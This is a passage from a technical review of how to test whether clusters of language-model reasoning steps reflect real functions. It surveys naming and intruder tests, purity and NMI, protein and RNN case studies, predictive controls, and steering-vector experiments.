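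*ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé et al., 2025) tested how well people could apply a category to new documents. It studied topic models, which sort documents mainly by subject, but the procedure works equally well for K-means.

1. An annotator reads seven documents from a topic and its 15 main keywords, and writes a name for the category.
2. The annotator rates from 1 to 5 how well each of seven more documents fits. These range from strong to weak members, and a further document from outside the topic serves as a control.
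3. The researcher compares the ratings with the topic model's own scores. For K-means, the score would be a document's closeness to the centroid.

They also measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. It averaged 0.80 for topics built from known Wikipedia categories. For discovered topics, it ranged from 0.55 to 0.71 on Wikipedia articles and from 0.31 to 0.37 on summaries of US legislation. The best language models agreed with the annotators about as well as another person would.

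This supports using a language model to judge how people would read a cluster. But a person and a language model can agree on a name because both respond to the same wording, so their agreement doesn't show how the model under study uses the sentences.

### Finding the intruder

In an intruder test, a judge sees several members of a cluster and one outsider and has to find the outsider, so the cluster doesn't need a name. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) applied this test to 56 directions from sparse autoencoders trained on a small language model. Each trial had four short passages that activated the direction and one that didn't, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

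The researchers served as the human judges and found the intruder 65% of the time. With the passages that activated a direction most strongly, they found it 78% of the time, another sign that the clearest examples make a group look more coherent than it is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the directions much as the human judges did (a rank correlation of 0.85), although it tended to score them lower. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B found only 27% of the intruders, so the score depends on the judge.

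Even a reliable judge can find the intruder from a simple cue, such as which amino acids are highlighted. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 5,640 intruder trials on directions from Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. A language model found the intruder in 34.3% of the trials, while a simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids found it in 36.3%. Of the 17 directions that passed the language model's test, 16 also passed with a rule of this kind.

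Counting words could play the same role for reasoning steps. If a method based on word counts picks out the intruder as often as the judge does, the test gives no evidence that the cluster reflects function beyond wording. The researcher can also choose intruders that look like members. Among sentences that check earlier results, "12 × 8 = 96" would be a much better intruder than "We need the number of bottles."

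None of these studies tested names for K-means clusters of mean-pooled reasoning steps. But the evidence suggests that language models can replace human readers in many of these tests, and that the models' confidence in a name is a poor substitute for testing it.

### Purity and normalised mutual information

If the sequences already have trustworthy labels, the researcher can compare them with the clusters directly. Purity assigns each cluster its most common label and measures the share of sequences that match:

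purity = (1/N) Σₖ maxⱼ nₖⱼ

where N is the number of sequences and nₖⱼ is the number in cluster k with label j.

In the bottle example, sentences 1 and 2 restate the problem, 3 and 4 calculate, and 5 and 6 check. With K = 3, only sentence 6 has a different label from the majority in its cluster, so purity is 5/6, or 83%. With K = 6, every sentence has its own cluster, so purity is 100% even though nothing has been grouped. This would happen with any dataset, so a purity score means little without the number of clusters. Purity also depends on how common each label is. If 70% of sentences were calculations, putting everything in one cluster would give 70% purity.

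Normalised mutual information (NMI) takes the number and sizes of the clusters into account. It uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the label of a randomly chosen sequence is:

H(L) = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of sequences with label j. H(C) is the same quantity for clusters. The mutual information I is the amount by which knowing the cluster reduces the uncertainty about the label, and

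NMI = 2I / (H(L) + H(C))

An NMI of 1 requires the clusters and the labels to match one to one, so clusters that are merely finer than the labels lose points. Suppose four functions are equally common in 1,200 sentences, and K-means divides each function into three equal clusters without a single mistake. Knowing the cluster then settles the function, so I = H(L) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. But H(C) = ln 12 ≈ 2.48, and

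NMI = 2 × 1.39 / (1.39 + 2.48) ≈ 0.72

Four equal clusters with 8% of their sentences misplaced evenly among the other functions would score 0.74. NMI thus prefers the clustering with errors to the one without. (Some versions of NMI divide by a different average of the two entropies. Dividing by the smaller one gives 1 in the first case, and dividing by the larger one gives 0.56, so a study should state its formula.)

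NMI also isn't corrected for chance. If each of the 1,200 sentences had its own cluster, the score would still be 0.33. For the six bottle sentences, it is 0.74 with three clusters and 0.76 with six, one per sentence. Adjusted mutual information corrects for chance and gives one-sentence clusters a score of 0. Okcu and colleagues report an NMI of 0.131 for their maze clusters, which is probably too low to be explained by overly fine clusters alone.

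### Proteins with known relatives

Protein clusters can be compared with labels that don't come from reading the clusters. Orthologues are genes, or the proteins they encode, that descend from a single gene in a common ancestor and separated when the species split. Minotto and colleagues tried to recover them by using ESM-2, a protein language model, to turn each protein into one vector of 2,560 numbers. They don't explain how they combined the vectors of the individual amino acids. They set K to half the number of proteins, so the average cluster contained two.

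Two methods were then used to extract pairs from the clusters. One took every pair of proteins from different species in a cluster. The other took only the protein nearest the centroid and the next nearest from another species. Precision is the share of extracted pairs that are orthologues according to a reference database, and sensitivity is the share of the database's pairs that the method finds.

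| Species | Nearest pairs: precision | Nearest pairs: sensitivity | All pairs: precision | All pairs: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse and human | 98.3% | 13.9% | 92.0% | 21.6% |
| Frog and zebrafish | 94.8% | 4.7% | 93.1% | 17.3% |
| Two malaria parasites | 92.2% | 60.4% | 72.3% | 64.0% |
| 13 species from across the tree of life | 91.4% | 3.1% | 80.1% | 19.2% |
| Seven parasites | 90.5% | 13.6% | 63.7% | 20.9% |

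The precision is impressive because orthologues are rare among all possible pairs. The two malaria parasites have about 26 million cross-species pairs, of which fewer than 5,000 are orthologues, so a random pair would be an orthologue about 0.02% of the time. The low sensitivity is partly due to the method, since taking one pair from each of 22,543 clusters can find at most 24% of the 92,063 mouse–human pairs. Precision was lower, at 59% to 87%, for orthologues with exactly one counterpart in each species, which the researchers extracted from clusters of matching size.

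Some of the errors may be in the reference, which is itself the output of another clustering method. Of 274 apparently false pairs from the malaria parasites, 126 were listed as orthologues in a second database. The researchers also used known answers to choose K, comparing values by how well the resulting clusters recovered the orthologues. A study of reasoning steps without labels couldn't choose K this way.

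Grigson and colleagues give a more doubtful example of clusters that disagree with labels. Hierarchical clustering of a set of bacterial proteins with 29 functional labels scored best on the Calinski-Harabasz index at 48 clusters. They suggest such clusters could help refine the labels. That may be right, but some of the extra clusters could reflect protein length, because Grigson and colleagues summed the vectors for each protein's overlapping three-amino-acid pieces instead of averaging them.

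### What common descent shows about function

Orthologues often keep the same function in different species, so biologists use well-studied proteins to annotate their relatives. But related proteins can acquire new roles, especially after a gene is duplicated within a species, and unrelated proteins can evolve the same role independently. Recovering orthologues therefore shows that ESM-2's vectors reflect ancestry and makes a shared biological function likely, but does not prove it for any particular pair. It is even weaker evidence that the proteins play the same role in ESM-2's own computation.

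Littmann, Bordin and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering FunFams using sequence embeddings improves EC purity*, tested biological function more directly. They compared protein families whose members are meant to share a single function with enzyme numbers, which classify the reactions that proteins catalyse. Of 22,830 families with enzyme numbers, 7% contained proteins with different numbers.

They then split the families into smaller clusters. They averaged the amino-acid vectors from ProtBERT, another protein language model, over each protein and trained a small network to move related proteins closer together. For the clustering, they used DBSCAN, a density-based method, instead of K-means. Because smaller clusters are purer by chance, they compared the results with random splits that had the same cluster sizes. In families with mixed functions, an average of 63% of the new clusters contained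 only one enzyme annotation, compared with 38% for the random splits. (This is a stricter kind of purity, because a single exception makes the whole cluster impure.)

They also checked for the opposite error and found that 81% of the enzyme numbers occurred in only one cluster of a family, or 63% if each outlier counted as its own cluster. Together, these checks make it unlikely that the gain in purity came only from splitting the families into small pieces.

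The vectors could still reflect little more than similar amino-acid sequences, just as clusters of reasoning steps might reflect similar wording. On 116 mixed families that the researchers built from sequence similarity alone, clustering the vectors gave an average purity of 46%, and clustering by sequence similarity gave 42%. Both figures have a margin of error of nine percentage points, so this is little evidence that the vectors add anything. The vectors had a clearer advantage on the original families.

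### Networks whose states are known

The closest test of the third claim, that clusters match units of a network's own computation, comes from small recurrent networks. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, trained such networks on 59 artificial languages. Each language is defined by a finite-state machine with at most 12 states, so the researchers knew which state the machine was in after every symbol. They clustered the networks' hidden states after single symbols, without pooling, and called a clustering perfect if no cluster contained hidden states from different machine states.

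They analysed 1,350 networks with at least 80% accuracy. In the table, n is the number of states in the true machine.

| K | Perfect clusterings | Share of networks |
|---|---|---|
| n | 49 | 4% |
| 2n | 209 | 15% |
| 4n | 432 | 32% |
| 6n | 629 | 47% |
| 8n | 783 | 58% |

K-means almost always failed when K was set to the correct number of states. A classifier trained with the true states separated them perfectly in 91% of the networks, so the information was usually there. But a network can use several regions for one state, for example a different region for each symbol that leads to it, and K-means needs at least one centroid for each region. A reasoning model could also use several regions for one function. If "checking" occupies five regions, setting K to the number of functions would merge some of those regions with other functions.

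The clusterings for K = 8n used an average of 67 clusters for about 10,000 hidden states, so the result isn't just an effect of tiny clusters. Mean shift, a method in the same study that looks for peaks in density, does show this effect. At its finest setting, it gave perfect clusterings for 1,331 networks, but in some cases it divided about 2,500 hidden states into more than 1,400 clusters.

Muškardin and colleagues avoided NMI as their main score because it penalizes finer clusters. They measured how mixed the states were within clusters and reported the number of clusters separately. In the networks they followed during training, the clusters became less mixed as accuracy rose, with correlations between −0.87 and −0.96. This suggests that the match between clusters and states came from what the networks learned and not only from the input.

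Even so, K-means with K = 8n mixed states in 42% of the networks, severely in the worst case. But the experiments suggest a way to merge clusters that are too fine. The researchers turned perfect clusterings into machines with one state per cluster, then merged the states that led to the same outputs for every possible continuation, regardless of how close their centroids were. This recovered the original machines.

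## Whether cluster membership predicts what the model does

A cluster's name describes the text of its sentences. If the cluster also reflects something the model does, knowing that a sentence belongs to it should improve predictions of the model's behaviour, such as whether it will backtrack or answer correctly. This test is valid only if the researcher did not use that outcome to form or name the clusters. If a judge names a cluster "errors" after seeing which traces ended in wrong answers, the cluster's link with wrong answers is not new evidence, because the judge used those answers to choose the name.

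The prediction also has to work on traces not used to build the clusters and improve on simple predictors such as length and position. Otherwise a useless cluster can look informative. For example, if the sentences are split at random, a cluster of sentences from a single trace with a wrong answer would seem to predict errors perfectly in the held-out half.

If cluster membership predicts what the model does, that would mainly support the claim that the clusters are a useful summary. Dividing adults into three clusters by height would help predict who plays professional basketball, even though there are no gaps between the clusters. A functional group should usually pass this test, but a cluster can pass without being a functional group.

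### Decisions in a maze

Okcu and colleagues could measure the outcome from the model's choices instead of its text. At each step through the maze, gpt-oss-20b reasoned and then chose one of four moves. The researchers analysed the reasoning behind 1,276 decisions from 95 runs. They interrupted each reasoning trace at up to 80 points, usually 20 tokens apart, added a fixed phrase that forced an immediate answer, and read off the probability of each move. The most probable move is the model's preferred action at that point, and it changed six times per decision on average. The researchers define commitment as the point after which the preferred action stayed the same, which typically came about halfway through the trace.

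To form the clusters, they divided the traces into 153,622 sentences and averaged the hidden states of each sentence at layer 15. They sampled 25,000 of these averages and kept 100 principal components, which explained 78% of the variance, before running K-means with K = 12. HDBSCAN had left most of the sentences unassigned, so the 12 clusters are best understood as regions of the space, with no evidence of gaps between them.

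The researchers also had gpt-oss-20b label sentences by function, and compared its labels with their own on 152 sentences. Its precision, the share of its labels that were right, was 91% for concluding or answering, 78% for solving, 73% for reading the maze and only 32% for checking. The clusters matched the labels poorly (an NMI of 0.131), so the researchers numbered them C0 to C11 instead of naming them. This was sensible, because the name "checking" would have relied on labels that were wrong about two-thirds of the time.

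### Controls for progress through the trace

After commitment, C11's share of sentences rose by 12.8 percentage points and C5's fell by 9.8. This is weak evidence of a link with the decision, because sentences after commitment also come later in the trace. A trace might start with reading the maze and end with the answer regardless of when the model commits to a move.

The share of sentences labeled as concluding or answering rose from 1% before commitment to 12% after it. When the researchers replaced each commitment point with a position drawn from traces of similar length, they found that ordinary progress through the trace could explain this increase. It could not fully explain why the share labeled as reading the maze fell from 68% to 29%, or why the share labeled as solving rose from 25% to 45%.

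For the clusters, they used a position-matched control, comparing each commitment sentence with one from a similar position in the same decision. Using the same decision also keeps the maze and the figure's location the same.

| Cluster | Share of commitment sentences | Share of position-matched sentences |
|---|---|---|
| C10 | 14.0% | 5.9% |
| C9 | 11.6% | 8.4% |
| C2 | 9.3% | 6.8% |
| C5 | 15.1% | 13.5% |
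| C7 | 5.5% | 4.5% |

The paper gives no margins of error for these shares. A rough calculation, assuming the comparison includes all 1,276 decisions and they are independent, puts the difference at about seven standard errors for C10, 2.7 for C9, 2.3 for C2 and just over 1 for the other two. With 12 clusters to test, a cautious threshold would be about 2.9 standard errors, so only C10 clearly passes. Decisions from the same run are probably not fully independent, which would make the true margins wider.

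The researchers then looked at every change in the preferred action, not just the final one. About 4.6% of sentences contain at least one change. For their shuffled-event control, they moved the changes to random sentences within the same decision and counted how often each cluster coincided with them. The table shows each cluster's rate at real changes divided by its rate at shuffled ones. Because a shortest route through the maze is known, they could also separate changes that made the preferred move worse from those that made it better.

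| Cluster | Any change | Optimal to suboptimal | Suboptimal to optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | 1.65 | 2.07 | 1.77 |
| C10 | 1.64 | 1.48 | 1.59 |
| C9 | 1.41 | 1.45 | 1.44 |
| C5 | 1.33 | 1.26 | 1.35 |

All four clusters remained significant after a correction for testing many clusters. But changes are more common early in a trace, and the shuffling doesn't preserve their position. The chance of a change between one interruption and the next fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of a trace to 1.9% in the last. The average is about 7.8%, given six changes over roughly 77 interruptions. A cluster that occurred only in the first tenth would coincide with changes about 1.7 times as often as chance, whatever it contained. C6 and C5 both became less common after commitment, so position could explain much of their result.

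C10 is more convincing because it also stands out in the position-matched comparison. However, the two results aren't independent. A commitment is normally the last change in a decision, so up to 18% of the sentences with a change are also commitment sentences.

### From association to prediction

The best-supported conclusion is that C10 is associated with revising a decision. It was about as common when the model abandoned a good move as when it abandoned a bad one, so it doesn't seem specific to noticing mistakes and can't be used to tell whether a revision is an improvement.

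The association is also too weak to predict individual changes well. If 4.6% of all sentences contain a change, and C10 is 1.64 times as common at changes as it is overall, then about 7.5% of C10 sentences contain one. 86% of commitments occur outside C10.

The association also doesn't show that C10 can forecast a change. The average for a sentence includes tokens written after the change, so the cluster could reflect a revision that has already happened. Wording could also explain the association, since a sentence that names a new move might fall in C10 because of its words and might also make the model more likely to give that move when forced to answer. Clustering the sentences by word counts would show how much of the association is due to wording. The researchers also don't report testing the clusters on held-out runs.

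They ran stricter tests of other predictors. One test predicted, from points where the preferred move was optimal, whether it would become suboptimal within the next three sentences. The score is higher when the points ranked as riskiest do precede such a change, and a random ranking would score 0.066. On held-out runs, a baseline that used progress through the trace, current confidence and the latest shift in the move probabilities scored 0.273. Adding the model's answers to questions about the maze raised this to 0.334, with a 95% interval for the improvement of 0.014 to 0.123. Repeating this test with cluster membership in place of those answers would be much more informative than the comparisons above.

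Baselines also matter for the estimate of how settled a choice was. Hidden states gave a rank correlation of 0.77, but a baseline based on length reached 0.64, and position alone reached 0.37. Much of the apparent signal about the model's decision was therefore available from the length of its reasoning.

### Many traces for the same prompt

Another experiment used clusters to predict whether a model would reach the right answer. The researchers generated 1,000 traces for each of seven problems, mostly with gpt-oss-20b, and cut them into short pieces that each expressed one idea. They embedded the pieces with a separate text-embedding model instead of using the reasoning model's hidden states. They then used agglomerative clustering, required every pair in a merged cluster to be similar, and had another language model judge borderline merges. The average trace was 316 tokens long and became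 a path through 33 clusters.

To measure the outcome, they took about 100 partial traces for a problem, had the model finish each one 150 times and recorded the share of correct answers. This is more informative than a single ending because the same beginning can lead to both right and wrong answers. For each partial trace, they then found the 20 complete traces whose clusters matched it best and averaged their outcomes.

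Some matches counted more than others. If p is the share of traces through a cluster that ended correctly, a match in that cluster had weight 1 − H, where

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A cluster with p = 0.5 had no weight, and one with p = 0.9 had a weight of 0.53.

This method had the lowest average error over six test puzzles. It did considerably better than three methods that compared text embeddings directly, without clusters. The researchers concluded that the clusters were crucial to the procedure, but guessing 50% for every partial trace also beat all three of those methods.

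This makes the comparison much less impressive. The error measure is the square root of the average squared error. If the true shares are 90% and 10%, guessing 50% for both gives an error of 40 points, and guessing 40% for both gives about 41. A method with almost no information and a slight bias can therefore do worse than always guessing 50%. For partial traces with very mixed outcomes, the methods without clusters mostly predicted between 30% and 50%. Beating them shows that they were poor baselines, but it doesn't show how much the clusters contribute.

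The results seem to support a weaker claim, that the clusters keep some useful information from the original traces. The clusters apparently beat the constant guess too, and they did about as well as Gemini 3 Pro when it saw 20 example traces, even though the clustered version takes up only a thirty-fifth of the space of the original traces. The researchers describe the predictions as imperfect and say that no method did very well.

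The model's average success rate on each puzzle would be a better constant. Suppose the true shares for one puzzle average 80%, with a standard deviation of 30 points. Always guessing 80% gives an error of 30 points, compared with 42 for always guessing 50%. So a method could comfortably beat the 50% guess by learning only how hard the puzzle is, and nothing about the partial trace.

The weights also complicate the comparison because they use the outcomes of earlier traces, whereas the methods without clusters weighted matches only by similarity. Removing the weights made the clustered method significantly worse, so some of its advantage came from this extra information. But clusters make such weights possible, because a piece of text has to recur before anyone can count how often it leads to a correct answer.

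The partial traces also came from the same 1,000 traces that the researchers had clustered. Unless they excluded the full trace that a partial trace was cut from, it could be among the 20 best matches. The effect is probably small, since one trace has only about a twentieth of the total weight, but holding out whole traces would rule it out. The clusters did much better than the methods without clusters when nearly all continuations ended the same way, but worse when the outcome was close to even.

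### Changing the approach and observing the clusters

A researcher can also set the model's behaviour and predict the cluster. In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) had eight models solve mathematics problems and ran K-means on one vector per solution. Each vector combined how active each part of the model was during the reasoning with how sensitive the model's predictions of its own text were to that part, rather than averaging hidden states.

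For 50 problems, Goudarzi and colleagues either requested different valid approaches or only reworded the prompt. Their criteria, set in advance, were that solutions fall in more than one cluster for at least half of the problems with several approaches, and that at least 70% of the reworded prompts stay in the original prompt's cluster. Changing the approach changed cluster membership in seven of eight model conditions, while rewording largely preserved it.

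The two rates are not directly comparable, because a problem with several approaches has more chances to produce a difference. Suppose there are two clusters, and every solution has a 16% chance of landing in the less common one for its problem, regardless of the prompt. Then 27% of reworded prompts would change cluster, but 40% of problems with three requested approaches would count as shifted. The 50% criterion allows for some of this difference. More seriously, a new approach also changes the wording and length of the solution. The result is good evidence that the clusters depend on more than the problem's topic, but it doesn't show whether they depend on the approach itself or on the text it produces.

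### A template for predictive tests

For the maze, a test of whether clusters can forecast a change of mind might look like this:

1. Define the outcome as a change in the preferred action during the next three sentences.
2. Hold out a fifth of the runs. Choose K and fit the scaling, principal components and centroids on the other runs, then assign each held-out sentence to the nearest centroid.
3. Train a baseline on the progress so far, the current confidence and the words in the current sentence.
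4. Train a second predictor with the same information plus the sentence's cluster, and measure the improvement on the held-out runs.
5. Resample whole runs to get a margin of error for the improvement.
6. Repeat the test with cluster labels shuffled among sentences at similar positions in the same run.

Which outcome to record depends on the question. The correctness of the final answer is easy to record, but *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that it doesn't identify the kind of failure or the step where it happened. The paper therefore estimates the chance of still reaching a correct answer by continuing partial traces many times. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues also used repeated continuations, to predict when a model would stop reasoning. They generated 50 continuations of each partial trace in their test set and kept only the traces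 for which at least 45 continuations agreed.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied the hidden state of each reasoning token into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was right. A classifier could predict this from the hidden state on held-out questions, with an average ranking score of 0.84 for a Llama model and 0.80 for a Qwen model, where guessing gives 0.5. They used labelled single tokens instead of clusters, but comparing this outcome across clusters could show whether some contain more useful states than others.

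Splitting by run or question matters because sentences from one trace share an outcome. 100 traces of 144 sentences each give 14,400 sentences but only 100 final answers. Comparing accuracy between two halves of the traces has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, but treating every sentence as independent would make it appear to be only 1.6 points. The effect on a predictor's score can be small, though a researcher has to run the grouped version to find out. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports that ignoring the grouping by question changed its results by at most two points.

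The baseline should include problem difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used hidden states to predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had stated it. Adding the hidden states to a baseline of the model's token probabilities improved it a lot. When the baseline also included six facts about the question, such as prompt length and proof depth, it scored 0.681 on the same ranking measure, while the hidden states alone scored 0.683. Adding the hidden states to this baseline raised its score by only about 0.05.

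A single number sometimes predicts a model's behavior about as well as a complicated method does. When Ivanova and colleagues tried to detect whether a model had agreed with a user because the user had stated an opinion, the uncertainty of the model's answer during its reasoning worked about as well as their best methods. In some of their other tests, they balanced the two outcomes within each prompt and within bands of similar length, so that neither the prompt nor the length could predict the outcome.

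Two further comparisons show what the clusters contribute. The first uses 12 random sentences as centroids and assigns every sentence to the nearest one. If these regions predict as well as the K-means clusters, the exact K-means boundaries don't improve prediction. The second trains a predictor on the full sentence vectors to show how much information the clusters discard. A result shows that membership is predictive only if membership itself is the predictor. *How Hard Does It Think?* finds lower reasoning energy in incorrect traces within some clusters, especially those it associates with final verification. The predictor there is energy, and the clusters only define the groups within which it is compared.

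Testing each cluster separately requires a correction. With 12 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%, and with 200 clusters about ten would pass by chance. A common correction sorts the clusters by p-value, smallest first, and finds the last one whose p-value is at most 0.05 × i / K, where i is its place in the order. That cluster and all those before it count as significant. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the reported clusters to 5%. Alternatively, the researcher can first run a single test of the improvement from all clusters together, and examine individual clusters only if the result is significant.

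A final test should use a different kind of problem. Ivanova and colleagues tried to predict from a trace whether a model would later report more or less confidence in its answer than usual. Methods trained on ethical dilemmas had some success on new dilemmas, but all were close to chance on mathematics puzzles.

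## Whether intervening on a cluster changes the model's behaviour

A cluster can predict a model's behaviour without contributing to it. In the maze study of Okcu and colleagues, one cluster was associated with changes in the model's preferred move, but something else could have caused both. For example, the mention of a locked door might make the model prefer another move and separately shift its hidden states into that cluster's region. The cluster would then predict the change well, but preventing the shift would not affect which move the model prefers.

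To find out whether a model uses a pattern, a researcher has to alter the pattern and see whether the behaviour changes. The usual method is steering, which adds a vector to the model's hidden states while it runs.

### From a cluster to a steering vector

The simplest steering vector runs from the average of all the sequence vectors, m, to the centroid of the cluster, c:

v = c − m

Without the subtraction, the vector would include the large component that all hidden states tend to share. It makes little difference whether the researcher subtracts the average of all the sequences or only of those outside the cluster. If the cluster holds a share p of the sequences and the others average r, then m = pc + (1 − p)r, so

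v = (1 − p)(c − r)

The direction is the same, and only the length differs.

During generation, the researcher adds αv to the hidden states at one layer, where the number α sets the strength. In the bottle example, m is about (5.2, 2.7) and the centroid of the "doubting" cluster is (2, 7), so v is about (−3.2, 4.3). Adding v to a hidden state at the "calculating" centroid, (8, 2), moves it to (4.8, 6.3), which is closest to the "doubting" centroid. This move follows from the arithmetic, so it isn't a finding. The researcher still has to test whether the model then goes back to check its work more often, and should choose that measure before steering.

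*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) built vectors this way from labelled passages instead of clusters. GPT-4o marked where three reasoning models backtracked, expressed uncertainty, tested an example or added knowledge. On 50 new tasks, adding a behaviour's vector generally made the behaviour more common, and subtracting the vector made it less common. However, if the vector only made the model write words such as "Wait", a labeller that relies on those words would still report more backtracking.

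One way to build a steering vector is to average activations over each labelled passage and the token just before it, because that token's activations may already determine the behaviour that follows. A mean-pooled sentence vector leaves that token out, so it represents a behaviour already under way and may work poorly for starting one.

Some methods steer with K-means centroids. *Prototype-Based Dynamic Steering for Large Language Models* (2025) clusters the changes in activations that accompany step-by-step reasoning and combines the centroids into a steering vector for each new problem. It measures accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, which tests whether the centroids are useful, but not whether each one induces a particular strategy. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) uses principal components to assign vectors to clusters,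 then computes the centroids from the original vectors so that it can add them to hidden states.

### Controls for a steering test

A large enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes, so the cluster's vector has to do better than other vectors.

| Control vector | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| A random direction of the same length | Any push of this size has the effect |
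| A vector from shuffled cluster labels, rescaled to the same length | Any direction in which the data vary has the effect |
| A vector from another cluster | Any cluster's vector has the effect |
| A vector that alters predictions on unrelated text equally | The cluster's vector only disturbs the model more |

A random direction is the weakest control for an intervention. In 2,880 dimensions, it typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given direction, so only about 2% of its length lies along a direction that affects the model's behaviour. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates hidden states within a plane to control refusals, found little or no effect in five of six models when two random directions defined the plane.

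Shuffling the cluster labels gives a harder test, and shuffling them only among sentences at similar positions makes it harder still. If a cluster contains mostly late sentences, its shuffled version will too, so the control vector will keep the part of the cluster's direction that reflects position.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) applied most of these controls to vectors from labelled answers, covering seven behaviours in four models. Raj chose each layer and strength on one part of the data, then tested them unchanged on another. The learned vectors clearly outperformed random vectors, vectors from shuffled labels and vectors matched for disturbance. But many settings that had looked harmless failed on the new data. By a cautious statistical criterion, only 37.5% of the settings both produced the behaviour and lost no more than one percentage point on three general benchmarks. The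 share rose to 72.7% when the limit was three points.

Steering results can also depend on the answer format. If most examples of a behaviour have "A" as their answer, the vector may push the model toward that letter rather than toward the behaviour. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random vectors of equal length. The average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original answer encoding and zero with the reversed one. A steering study should therefore measure the behaviour in more than one format.

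### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues used steering to investigate what reasoning models learn that their base models lack. They studied nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Four of the reasoning models, the ORZ series, were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts. Four were trained by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the reasoning traces of a stronger one. The ninth, QwQ-32B, was trained with both methods.

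To find types of reasoning, they trained sparse autoencoders, in place of K-means, on each reasoning model's averages for about 430,000 sentences. The autoencoders had 5 to 50 directions, at most three of which could be active for any sentence. A language model named each direction from 100 of the sentences that activated it most and 100 random ones. Three scores, all from another language model, helped them choose the layer and the number of directions:

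- Consistency is how accurately the judge can tell sentences in a category from others, given its name and description.
- Completeness is how well the judge thinks sentences fit the category assigned to them.
- Independence is the share of category pairs that the judge rates as less than half similar.

The average of the three scores rose with the number of categories but began to level off at 10 to 20, and they chose between 5 and 15 for each model. The completeness score doesn't show whether a type of reasoning is missing, because the judge rates each sentence only against its assigned category. They also rescaled the scores within each model so that its worst configuration received 0 and its best 1. The rescaled scores therefore rank one model's configurations, but don't show whether its best set of categories is good or how it compares with another model's.

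To check the names, a person named the 15 categories of ORZ-7B without seeing the language model's names. Eight names matched, six matched partly and one didn't. The matches support the language model's names. But the person tended to name the subject ("Calculate physical properties") and the language model the operation ("Applying Known Formulas"), which suggests that some categories can be read as topics. Agreement between people and the judge that produced the three scores was only moderate, at 0.45 to 0.52 on scales where 1 is perfect.

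They also trained the ORZ-7B autoencoder from five random seeds and paired the directions between every two runs. On average, 93.3% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.7, compared with about 30% in earlier work on much larger autoencoders. This figure may overstate how stable the directions are, because the appendix reports that directions within a single autoencoder often had cosines near 1. If that is also true of ORZ-7B, even wrongly paired directions could pass the threshold. Pairing the directions at random would show how high the rate could be without any real match.

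Venhoff and colleagues trained the steering vectors separately instead of using centroids or the autoencoder's directions. They reasoned that the autoencoder finds directions that explain variance, which don't necessarily affect behaviour. They fed the reasoning model's traces to the base model and found the tokens where the base model's prediction differed from the next token in the trace. The autoencoder assigned each of these tokens a category. They then trained one vector per category, along with a small network that sets the steering strength, to make the base model predict the trace's token.

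The result is a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model runs alongside it. If both predict the same token, the hybrid writes it. Otherwise, the autoencoder uses the reasoning model's hidden state to pick a category, and the hybrid steers the base model with that category's vector. The table shows how much of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models the hybrid closed.

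| Reasoning model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Hendrycks-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% |
| ORZ-1.5B | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| ORZ-7B | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| ORZ-32B | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% |
| R1-Distill-8B | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

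The average is about 76% for the models trained by reinforcement learning. For the distilled models, the average over all three tests is about 8.5%. The paper reports 11%, which is consistent with averaging only the first two tests.

Percentages of a gap can exaggerate differences. Steering gained about nine points both for ORZ-0.5B on MATH500, where that was 95% of the gap, and for R1-Distill-32B on GSM8K, where it was 32%. The fairest comparison is between ORZ-32B and R1-Distill-32B, which have the same base model and almost the same accuracy on GSM8K. Steering with the ORZ-32B vectors raised the base model's accuracy from about 69% to 95.5%, while the R1-Distill-32B vectors raised it to 78.4%, so the two still differ by 17 points when measured directly in accuracy.

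Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use operations its base model already has, whereas distillation adds or changes operations. They argue that the difference must lie in the steering vectors, since both kinds of model have similar accuracy and categories of similar quality. But the quality scores they cite were rescaled within each model, so they can't be compared across models. The hybrids also had to steer 12% to 24% of tokens for the distilled models and only 5% to 12% for the ORZ models, so the vectors had more to correct. They acknowledge that the lower recovery could reflect limits of their training method.

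### What the controls for the hybrid show

They ran four controls for ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B, averaged over GSM8K and MATH500.

| Version of the hybrid | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Complete | about 77% |
| Random category at each steered token | 20% to 28% |
| Random directions of equal length | −28% and −13% |
| Random directions and random categories | −8% and −1% |
| Steering at random positions | −8% for the smaller model, 28% for the larger |

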